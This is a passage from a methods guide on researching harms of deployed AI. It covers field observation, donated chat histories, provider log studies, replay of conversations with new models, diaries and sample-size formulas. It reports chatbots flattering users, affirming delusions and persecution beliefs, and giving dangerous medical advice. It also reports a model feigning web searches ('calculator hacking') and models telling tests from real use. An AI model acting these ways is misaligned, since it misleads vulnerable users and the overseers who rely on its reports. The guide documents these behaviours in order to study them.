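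A team can estimate how much its presence changes workers' behavior if the software records when an output appeared and when the worker approved it. With the workers' agreement, the team can compare approval times on the days of the visit with those from the weeks before. Long visits also help, since few people can keep up a performance for a whole shift while others are waiting. Rheams also worried that he would pass on his own opinions about AI, so he opened each interview by admitting that he might influence the answers. He says the conversations this started led to some of the study's most surprising findings.

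### Harms that take longer than the visit

Johnson and colleagues studied nine families for four weeks as they used an assistant called Nova, which was actually a team of researchers typing the replies. The families grew more comfortable with Nova over time, but their shared conversations became harder to follow because each week added new topics. A single visit in the first week would have missed both changes.

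Some changes take years to appear. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who joined after the program was introduced would correct its errors as well as those who had learned to judge cases without it. A team can't answer that by watching one group for a week. It could visit the same office after one month, six months and a year, or compare people hired before and after the program was introduced in a single visit. The comparison is quicker but less reliable, since newer staff are also less experienced.

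### Observers who built the product

A developer's own staff know the system and can sometimes get it repaired within weeks. But people who have worked on something for years tend to blame its failures on users. An engineer in one of the Thai clinics might have written that the nurses needed training in photography. That would have been true, but patients would still have had to make their journeys.

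Google's researchers reported the problems publicly, and Michael Abramoff, who runs a company with a competing eye-screening system, praised them for it in MIT Technology Review. Still, a company's own account can weaken a finding. Beede's post on Google's blog explains that the system might classify some pictures as ungradable, but it omits how many and does not mention the slow connections, both of which journalists reported.

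To guard against getting used to problems, the team can write down before the first visit what it would count as a failure, including failures that can happen even when the AI's output is correct. It can also give someone outside the company a random share of the field notes and have them list the problems without seeing the team's own list. If the outsider's list is much longer, the team has probably stopped noticing some problems.

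### What to do on seeing harm happen

An observer who sees a nurse about to act on a wrong drug dose should speak at once. No finding is worth a patient's injury, and staying silent to see whether the nurse notices would be an experiment that no one agreed to. Other cases are less clear, so the team should decide when observers will intervene before the first visit, and tell the workers and the buyer what it has decided.

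The rules for when an observer steps in can depend on how soon the harm would happen and whether anyone could still undo it. If someone is in immediate danger, the observer interrupts. If a false statement is about to enter a record or go out to a client, the observer waits for the person to finish reading, then raises it before they sign or send. If the harm is slow, such as a pupil who has stopped trying to solve problems alone, the observer writes it down and takes it to the team the same day, because interrupting would do little good and one visit gives little evidence to justify it. The previous section's confidentiality rule applies in all three cases, so the observer tells the worker first and gives them the chance to correct the error.

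The observer may be wrong, so it helps to raise the point as a question. "It says here that he takes warfarin. Did he mention that?" lets a doctor who knows the patient explain, and asking takes only a few seconds. An observer who doesn't know the work will miss things that ought to trigger the rule, which is another reason to have someone from the profession in the room. A nurse or social worker on the team may also have duties under their own professional code that no agreement with the buyer can remove.

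Interrupting a worker about an error changes the study, because the worker will check more carefully for the rest of the day. The team should mark everything after the interruption and leave it out of any count of how often people check. The team should also record the error and how far it had got, but it can't claim that the error would have reached the patient, since somebody further along might have caught it.

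A team can avoid some of this by building a safeguard into the study. In the Thai accuracy study, retina specialists read every photograph after the system had graded it, so they could catch cases it missed while the researchers went on learning how the system behaved. A team studying AI summaries could have a qualified person check each one at the end of the day. This is expensive, and it protects only the people whose files the team sees.

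A fault in the software will usually affect people in other offices as well, so the team should report it to the developer and the buyer as soon as it is reasonably sure, without waiting for the final report. The system may then change halfway through the fieldwork, as the referral rule did in Thailand. Visits before and after the change are not strictly comparable, and the team should analyse them separately.

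## Studying private conversations with chatbots

An observer can spend a shift beside a nurse, but few people would let one watch them ask a chatbot whether to leave their husband, and those who did would probably ask something else. People often use AI alone on a phone like this, so researchers have to study the record of the conversation or ask the person about it later. They have five main ways to do so.

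| Method | What researchers get | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Whole chat histories, often with the person's age and country | Everyone who declines, and whatever happened away from the chat |
| The provider's analysis of its own logs | Rates across a million or more conversations | The rest of each person's history, and any outside check |
| Replay with a new model | A forecast of misbehaviour before release | The user's reaction to the new reply |
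| Diaries and interviews | What the person did and felt afterwards | Scale, and anything the person did not notice or want to tell |
| Complaints posted online | Early signs of trouble, some from people who never used the product | Harms that nobody has noticed, and most ways of checking a story |

### Donated chat histories

In data donation, users export their own records, such as chat histories, and consent to share them with researchers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this easier because Article 15(3) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a platform processes about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) relies on this right and describes a ChatGPT export as containing the messages on both sides, the time of each, the model that replied and a list of the replies the user rated.

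Donated histories differ considerably from the public datasets that researchers often use instead. One such dataset, WildChat, contains chats from people who let researchers publish them in return for free access to ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people and found an average of 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 in WildChat and 2.6 among 300 of WildChat's heaviest users. A harm that takes twenty turns to develop would rarely appear in WildChat.

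In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) looked for dangerous medical advice in donated conversations. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The users uploaded 202,590 conversations, dating back to December 2022. Software sorted the conversations by topic and found 15,555 about health, from 754 of the users.

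Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the replies. They chose it so that no model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would grade ChatGPT's answers. Gemini read each reply with up to five exchanges of context and rated it from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and how good its warnings were. It combined these ratings into a safety score, where 1 means highly dangerous. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, and 3 or below counted as high-risk.

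By this measure, 20.6 percent of health conversations in Nigeria and 26.3 percent in Pakistan were high-risk, with India and Brazil in between. Most conversations scored well, and the median score was 6 in every country. Between 33 and 48 percent of conversations about symptoms and existing conditions were high-risk, compared with 8 to 12 percent of those about general health information. One user with severe anaemia received advice on diet and exercise when they needed urgent care.

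Scores of this kind don't account for who asked the question, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also checked whether each reply was safe for that particular user. Another model extracted lasting facts about the user from their earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness or a conflict at home, and the judge used this profile to score the same replies again. In one conversation, ChatGPT had recommended heavy exercises to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. The judge scored the conversation 6 without the profile and 1 with it, because the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine and the exercises could cause a hernia or an internal tear.

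Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, had enough history for a profile. Of those the judge had first rated low-risk, 25.8 percent were re-rated high-risk, while a much smaller share moved the other way. The "one in four" figure therefore applies to people who had already told ChatGPT something relevant to their health, and their conversations were riskier than average to begin with.

The two passes are harder to compare than they appear because the judge's instructions also changed. In the second pass, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella told the judge to look through the profile for anything that might put the user at additional risk, and let it take off a point for a highly vulnerable user or add one for a user with few vulnerabilities. They answer that the separate marks for likelihood, severity and warnings had no such rule, and that all three moved towards more risk in all four countries.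 This is good evidence that the one-point rule did not produce the result alone. But a judge told to look for extra danger may find some in almost any profile. Giving it the wrong person's profile for some conversations would have tested this.

One author checked the judge by reading 128 high-risk conversations and could name a concrete fault in each. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but it does not show how many bad replies the judge missed. No one observed what happened to the users' health. It is also unclear how much of a user's profile ChatGPT had access to when it replied, which affects how to fix the fault but not whether the advice was safe.

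The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in every country, and GPT-5.2 reversed the rise only in India and Nigeria. Longer conversations could explain some of the rise, since a conversation takes the score of its worst reply and a longer one has more chances to contain a bad reply. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not fall as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. The histories end in February 2026, so they don't cover later models.

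### Who agrees to donate

The study's participants do small online jobs for money and were willing to sell their chat histories. About two thirds were men, and four in ten were between 18 and 25. The one-in-five figure is therefore not an estimate for India or Brazil as a whole.

Some people won't donate their chats even when paid. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who donated their chats with people who refused, all of them users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Those who had used it for longer, told it more about themselves or were single were more likely to donate. Those with higher well-being and the most intensive users were less likely to donate. A donated sample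 may therefore have too many unhappy people, which would exaggerate harm, and too few heavy users, which could hide it. The 2025 paper adjusted its results with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and corrects for it, but the correction depends on the model's assumptions about why people decline.

Researchers can also study the chats of people who believe a chatbot has harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 such people, many of them members of a support group. A team that included a psychiatrist read the logs and drew up 28 things to look for, and an AI model labelled every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers' labels matched one another.

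More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side had declared romantic interest. The study covered only nineteen people who came forward, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Moore and colleagues also left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no ordinary conversations for comparison. Unlike the health study, theirs had evidence from outside the chat. Journalists had investigated the events in some of the logs, and the researchers interviewed many of the participants separately. Both sources supported what the logs showed.

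### The provider's own logs

A company that runs a chatbot can study its users' conversations without recruiting volunteers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to false beliefs (reality distortion), to moral judgments that were not really their own (value judgment distortion), or to actions they would not otherwise have taken (action distortion). Because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards, they measured the potential for each distortion rather than the harm itself.

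Nobody read the conversations. The analysis used Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study chats without exposing them, and went through four steps.

1. A small model discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.
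3. The same model wrote a summary of how the user and the chatbot had behaved in conversations at each level.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, using made-up quotes in place of real ones.

The researchers worked from the group descriptions and counts, which protects users but makes mistakes hard to catch. While developing the method, Sharma and colleagues noticed that the descriptions did not always match the transcripts.

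In Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for reality distortion appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100 and action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. In some of the severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it wrote romantic messages for the user to send, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait.

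The estimate that 1 in 1,300 conversations involves severe reality distortion is imprecise. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's, over 95 percent were within one level, so the model could have rated a conversation as severe that a person would call moderate. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If the model had rated one in ten moderate cases a level too high, they would make up about half of the severe ones. The order of magnitude is probably right, and that is enough to show a problem, because at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

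The analysis also examined each conversation separately. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's second pass shows that this can hide a lot, because the facts that made advice dangerous were often in an earlier chat. Dependence that grows over months would also be hard to see. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to look for changes over a year in a different set of chats, those that users had rated. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who gives ratings had changed.

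### Why users liked the troubling conversations

Claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and pressing either one shares the whole conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

The likely reason is that users got what they had asked for. They typed questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do", Claude gave them a firm answer, and they could rate it before seeing any consequences. This is an inference, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them.

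The pattern reversed when the conversation contained signs that someone had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral verdict, and ratings for these conversations fell below average. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". The method accounts for part of the reversal, because expressions of regret were among the signs the model used to identify these conversations.

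The exception was reality distortion, where people who had apparently come to believe something false, and acted on it, still gave more thumbs-up than average. One would expect this of an unrecognised harm, because someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on them will welcome a chatbot's agreement.

In the main sample, signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of a regretted action appeared in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds, since most people who regret sending a message do not go back and tell the chatbot.

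### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Logs record harm that has already reached users, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to use them before a model's release. The OpenAI team took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how many of these replies fell into each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from the simulation. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, up to GPT-5.4.

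Replay has an advantage over tests that people write, because a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was much closer to the share for real ones.

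In the headline result, replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), against 7 of 13 (54 percent) for "challenging prompts". These are real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. They exist only for some kinds of misbehaviour, which left 27 comparisons across three releases, and the 13 cases are those where the real rate changed by at least half. Over all 27, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. This smaller gap is closer to what a company preparing a release could expect, because the company does not know which rates are about to change a lot. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses among the 13 cases concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not predict any change.

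Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. Replay came closer in 11 of 20 categories but did not beat this forecast overall. It did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, coming closer in 8 of them.

Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Its error on unhealthy emotional reliance is more worrying for someone who studies private conversations. Replay predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage such reliance, slightly fewer than with the previous model, but the real rate was 32.1.

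The cause of this miss is uncertain. The method's design may have contributed, because replay adds a single reply to a conversation that another model shaped, whereas reliance develops between a person and the chatbot they are talking to. But early trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, and Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

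Even an accurate replay cannot show how users would have responded to the new reply, because they never see it. The team also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

### Diaries and interviews

To learn what people did after closing a chat, researchers have to ask them. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) did this in *Generative Confidants* with adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. After each such conversation over two weeks, participants filled in a form with 12 questions about why they had turned to the chatbot, what happened and how much they trusted it. They could also attach the transcript. The researchers sent reminders every few days and then interviewed each participant for 25 to 75 minutes.

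The study produced 92 diary entries and 75 transcripts. Participants could explain in their diaries why they trusted the chatbot, while the transcripts showed the language that may have encouraged that trust. The chatbots used much the same personal, positive and persuasive tone with everyone. Volpato and colleagues suggest that this tone builds trust but also makes it harder for people to keep in mind that they are talking to a machine, an effect participants would have struggled to report in a diary.

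The size and make-up of the group limit what the study can show. Of 178 people who showed interest, 61 met the criteria, 32 consented and 24 finished. The researchers sensibly excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, but this removed some of the people whom a bad reply could hurt most. A team looking for harm among such people would need to involve a clinician from the start. Keeping a diary may also change people's behaviour, as the presence of an observer may.

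*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) studied past conversations instead. It interviewed young adults who had dated an AI companion, then invited them to spend a week going through their old chats and posting screenshots to a private online board in response to set prompts. Because these conversations took place before the study began, participants could not have tailored them to the researchers. But participants chose what to share, and they probably left out exchanges that embarrassed them or that they thought were normal.

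A researcher can get closer to contextual inquiry by sitting with a user who scrolls through their own chat history and talks about it. The user keeps the phone and decides which chats to open. For each chat, it is worth asking what the user did next and who else was affected. A second interview some weeks later can reveal consequences that had not yet happened at the time of the first.

### What people complain about online

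In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. An AI model identified 575,000 as about harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Two researchers checked 50 of these posts and found that 70 percent were about AI harm, so the total is probably much too high. Nearly half of the posts also carried the label "user frustration", which includes complaints about prices and crashes.

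The main advantage of this approach is speed. About 8,500 posts expressed grief at losing an AI companion, and they peaked sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew the model GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Both peaks were visible within days. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent of this harm in the expert lists of AI risks they reviewed. A grader looking for bad replies would also have missed it, because the harm came from the replies stopping.

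Complaints can also reveal things that never enter a provider's logs. Some posts came from people who had been targeted with fake intimate images. Others described workarounds, such as using an AI tool in a private browser window so that the company could not link their activities. More than 70 percent of the posts concerned harm to the person posting.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and some posts are AI-written. Online complaints also leave out harms that users don't recognise. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who thanked Claude for confirming a false belief, for example, would not have posted a complaint. Complaints are still a good source of questions for a field team, particularly in the days after a product changes.

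### Whether logs make visits unnecessary

Logs are far better than observers for counting harms. An observer who watched a thousand Claude conversations would have about an even chance of seeing no severe reality distortion. Logs also preserve the exact words of the user and the chatbot, which people remember badly.

But a log doesn't show what happens outside the conversation. In one of the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge flagged, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. The log cannot show whether the parent followed the advice, asked a doctor anyway or had already booked the test, or what happened to the child. Similarly, when Claude wrote messages for people to send to former partners, the transcripts contain only the sender's account of how the messages were received. Bean and colleagues' experiment on medical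 advice has shown that what people take from a conversation can be quite different from what the chatbot wrote.

Logs can replace an observer for questions about what the chatbot wrote and how often, but not for questions about consequences. For those, logs are better used to choose whom to interview. A team could collect donated chat histories, score them, and invite some of the donors to an interview. It should include donors whose chats the judge cleared as well as those it flagged, because otherwise it will learn only about harms that the judge already detects. The interviewer shouldn't know which donors were flagged, since they may treat those people as victims. A home visit is worth the extra trouble when other people in the house act on the output, for example when a parent uses a chatbot to plan meals for a child with allergies.

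Researchers who recontact donors lose some of them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* recontacted its 767 donors and received 425 histories from them. Recontact also requires the team to know who the donors are, which conflicts with the usual way of protecting them. If researchers remove every identifier when the histories arrive, they can't ask a donor what happened next or help one whose last conversation was about suicide. Keeping a separate, locked list that links donors to histories makes both possible, but the list could also expose the donors. The team should decide whether to keep one before collecting anything. It should also tell donors whether anyone will read their chats soon enough to respond in an emergency, since in most donation studies nobody will.

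### What donors agree to

People who donate their complete ChatGPT history may be sharing three years of conversations, most of which they have forgotten. Clicking "I Agree" at the top of a form is weak consent for that. *The Rise of AI Companions* used a better method, a browser extension that ran on participants' own computers and let them read and redact passages before sending anything. Donors will tend to remove the passages that matter most for a study of harm, so the team should record how much each person removed, but not the content.

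Consent forms differ in what they let participants withdraw. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told participants before they exported their data that researchers could not delete a donated history on request, because it would no longer be linked to them. The warning was honest, but someone who remembers a particular conversation the next morning cannot have it removed. A short waiting period before the team destroys the link would let people change their minds and would have few drawbacks. Volpato and colleagues gave participants ten days to review their anonymised material and request removals.

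Later uses are harder to foresee. The recontact study matched people's ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, to measure how often they had used AI in their submissions. Its consent form said that the researchers might use a coded identifier to connect answers to "prior research records", but did not specifically mention chat histories. An ethics board approved the study, but a participant could easily have agreed without realising that the researchers would check their paid work against their private chats. A consent form should name the records that researchers will connect and state what they hope to learn from them.

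Removing names does not make a history anonymous, because someone who describes their illness, job and home town may be easy to recognise. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this problem with histories from the same donation project as the health study. It is also unclear when the names were removed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that a script on the participant's own machine removed them before the upload, while *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same 1,252 histories, describes automated cleaning immediately after they arrived. Both may have happened. The timing matters to donors because cleaning on arrival means the researchers' computers hold the names, however briefly.

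Some researchers buy access instead. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used conversations about money and health from Measure Protocol, a company that pays people who choose to share their data. The researchers never received names and kept the chats within the team. Buying access is convenient, but researchers then depend on consent that another company obtained, so they should read the wording that contributors saw. Payment complicates consent in any of these arrangements. The health study's donors received pay in line with their local minimum wage, which is fair for their time, but someone short of money may sell a history they would rather have kept.

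### People named in someone else's chat

People who donate their conversations can consent only for themselves, but those conversations often include details about partners, children, parents and colleagues. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, about 11 percent of women's health conversations in Nigeria concerned a dependent. Sharma and colleagues found that the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people were thinking or feeling. Claude had called some of these people "narcissistic" or "abusive" based on one side's account.

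*From Retrieval to Synthesis* borrows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A woman who tells her husband about a miscarriage may accept that he mentions it to a friend. She has probably not considered that he will type it into a chatbot, much less sell the transcript to a university.

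Researchers can't ask permission from everyone mentioned in a donated conversation, and trying would reveal the donor's private conversations to those people. They can still limit the harm by letting donors leave out whole conversations about other people, deleting details of third parties that the study does not need, and publishing paraphrases instead of quotations. Rowe and colleagues paraphrased the Reddit posts they cite and released only summaries, so that nobody could find the writer by searching for the words. They also accept that posting in public is not consent to research. Mutual friends could still recognise a former partner from a paraphrase, so researchers should also change or omit identifying circumstances.

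### Who decides which questions get asked

Anthropic and OpenAI can study millions of conversations because they hold the data, and each company decided what to look for, which traffic to exclude and what to publish. Both published unflattering results about their products, and Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. But outside researchers who doubt the 1 in 1,300 figure cannot repeat the count, and neither study commits the provider to publishing worse findings.

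Outsiders have a few ways around this. Williams and colleagues found that replaying conversations from WildChat still gave informative forecasts, which were off by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 when they used recent private data. Users can also donate their conversations without the provider's permission, but this relies on the export button, which companies could make harder to use where the law doesn't protect it. The four countries in the health study are all outside the European Union.

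A regulator or research body could also ask providers to run an agreed analysis on their own logs and hand over only the counts. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave their models, so another company could run the same analysis. The request would have to specify the dates, the kinds of account to include and the model that rates the conversations, because a provider could change the counts by choosing these itself.

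## How many people to observe

Anthropic could search 1.5 million conversations for signs of harm, but a team that sits beside nurses or in people's kitchens is unlikely to manage more than about thirty visits. Whether thirty is enough depends on how often the harm occurs and how well the observers recognise it, and a short formula combines the two.

### The chance of seeing a harm at least once

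Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of sessions, where a session might be a shift, a home visit or a single chat. When it occurs, the observer notices it with probability q. One session then reveals the harm with probability p × q and shows nothing with probability 1 − pq. If the sessions are independent, meaning that what happens in one tells you nothing about the next, all n of them show nothing with probability (1 − pq)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing the harm at least once is

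1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If a harm occurs in one session in five and the observer always notices it, a team needs 14 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of missing it is 5.5 percent after 13 sessions and 4.4 percent after 14. If the observer notices the harm only a quarter of the time it occurs, the team needs 59 sessions.

| How often the harm occurs | Sessions needed if always noticed | If noticed half the time | If noticed a quarter of the time |
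|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 2 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 1 in 1,300 | about 3,900 | about 7,800 | about 15,600 |

The Thai clinics' photographs belong near the second row. The system rejected more than a fifth of them, so an observer would probably have seen a rejection within the first hour. The last row is the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. If each home visit included five chats, thirty visits would have an 11 percent chance of including at least one such conversation, and a team would need nearly 780 visits to be 95 percent sure of seeing one.

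### Where "five users" came from

Usability researchers have reasoned this way for decades. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted the same kind of curve to 11 software evaluations, five in which users tried the program and six in which evaluators inspected it. They noted that the person has to run into the problem (p) and the experimenter has to recognise it (q), but they estimated the two together as a single rate. It averaged 31 percent per person and ranged from 12 to 58 percent.

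If each person reveals 31 percent of the problems, five people reveal about 85 percent. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, therefore argued for spending a budget for 15 people on three rounds of five, with repairs after each round. This is sensible for a website, where a problem missed in the first round can wait for the second. But if the first round misses a harm from a deployed AI system, people continue to be hurt until a later round finds it.

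The 85 percent figure also assumes an average of 31 percent. At 12 percent, the rate for an office software package in the 1993 data, five people find fewer than half of the problems. Even with an average of 31 percent, some problems can be much more common than others. If half of a product's problems affect 60 percent of people and the other half affect 2 percent, five people will find nearly all of the first half and about a tenth of the second, or 54 percent overall, and nearly all the problems they miss will be rare ones.

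The share of problems found also depends on who happens to be chosen. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99 percent of the problems and others only 55 percent. The worst group of ten found 80 percent, and the worst group of twenty found 95 percent.

The usability firm UIE got a much worse result when it watched 18 people use a shopping site. They ran into 247 obstacles, including some serious ones that first appeared late in the study, and UIE estimated that the site had more than 600. UIE reports that the first five people found 35 percent of all the problems. This must mean 35 percent of the 247, because 35 percent of 600 would leave almost none for the other 13 people to find. The first five people therefore found about 14 percent of the estimated 600. Syntagm (2001), discussing the discrepancy,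 observed that traditional usability tests give people well-defined tasks. Field observers set no tasks, so they should expect results closer to UIE's than to Nielsen's.

### How much observers miss

For *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20 percent were found by all four evaluators and 46 percent by just one. The average evaluator therefore found roughly half of the group's total, even with the ability to rewind the tape, and the group may have missed problems too. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found similar disagreement among both experienced and novice evaluators, and about both severe and cosmetic problems.

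A q of one half is therefore optimistic for someone standing in a busy clinic. The easiest way to raise q is to add a second observer who takes notes separately. If each observer notices the harm a quarter of the time, at least one of them will notice it about 44 percent of the time, and the number of sessions needed falls from 59 to 33. The team spends slightly more hours in total but needs far fewer people willing to be watched. The gain shrinks if the observers share the same training and overlook the same things, which is another reason to pair a fieldworker with someone from the profession.

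Observing more sessions doesn't help when q is zero, as it is for an observer who can't tell that a chatbot's medical advice is wrong.

### What an uneventful study rules out

Surgeons had the same problem when they reported operations without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than about 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n (the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval). A surgeon who has done 300 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 1 percent, but not a lower one.

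The 3/n limit is looser for observers because it applies to pq, the share of sessions in which the harm occurs and the observer notices it. If observers notice no harm in thirty visits, that rules out only a harm they would notice in more than about a tenth of sessions. If they notice a quarter of cases, the harm could still be occurring in nearly 40 percent of sessions.

A study in which no harm is seen is still evidence against common harms. Kaur (2026) calculates how strong such evidence is for AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the rate is one in a thousand, 520 prompts without a failure barely help to distinguish the model from one that misbehaves half as often. With 520 prompts, a single failure is more informative than a clean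 result once the rate is below about 1 in 750. The same logic applies to field notes, where one well-documented case of a rare harm is more informative than dozens of visits at which nothing happened.

Laboratory researchers can forecast rare failures from a small sample because they can test the same prompt many times, but field teams can't watch the same nurse work through the same morning a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, even when it usually didn't, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

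### Why the real chance is lower still

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but a team usually watches several people in one office, or one person several times. Suppose one office in five has switched on a local setting that causes a harm in every session there. The harm then occurs in a fifth of all sessions, so by the formula 60 sessions are practically certain to reveal it. But if the 60 sessions take place in three offices, there is a 51 percent chance that none of those offices has the setting and the team never sees the harm.

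The same clustering makes estimates of how common a harm is less precise. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of sessions per site and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike sessions at one site are. With 20 sessions per site and an ICC of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so 60 sessions give about as much precision as 31 independent ones. An ICC of 0.05 is typical of teaching at clinical sites, and nobody has established a figure for harms from AI. Whatever that figure is, a team with time for 60 sessions should spread them over more sites.

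Relying on volunteers also lowers the chance of seeing a harm. Character.AI's most intensive users were less willing than others to donate their chats, and people in distress may well refuse to be observed. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users come to harm in half of their sessions. The harm then occurs in one session in ten across all users, and observing 29 sessions would be enough. If only one in five of the vulnerable users agrees to take part while everyone else does, the harm will occur in about 2.4 percent of the observed sessions, and the team will need to observe about 125.

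### Choosing people who are likely to be harmed

A single p can hide large differences between groups, and a team can find a harm with fewer observations by choosing groups in which it is more common. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion made up 8 percent of Claude.ai chats about relationships but less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all use. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such conversation, a team that always recognised them would need to observe 36 chats about relationships, but at least 299 about software. The rate also rose with the user's vulnerability.

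Qualitative researchers call this purposive sampling. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* lists some versions of it, including sampling extreme or deviant cases and sampling for maximum variation, which means covering as many different kinds of people as possible. A team looking for harm needs both. Extreme cases, such as a worker whose caseload has just doubled, raise p for the harms the team already suspects. Observing many kinds of people gives the team some chance of seeing harms it has not thought of.

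Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, simulated how far choosing sources deliberately, such as people to interview, reduces the number a researcher must consult to find every piece of information at least once. Each simulated population had 5,000 sources. When there were 101 pieces of information, which appeared on average in fewer than a tenth of the sources, a researcher choosing at random generally needed more than 1,000 sources. The researcher needed about 46 when every source had to add something new, and about 20 when always picking the source that would add the most.

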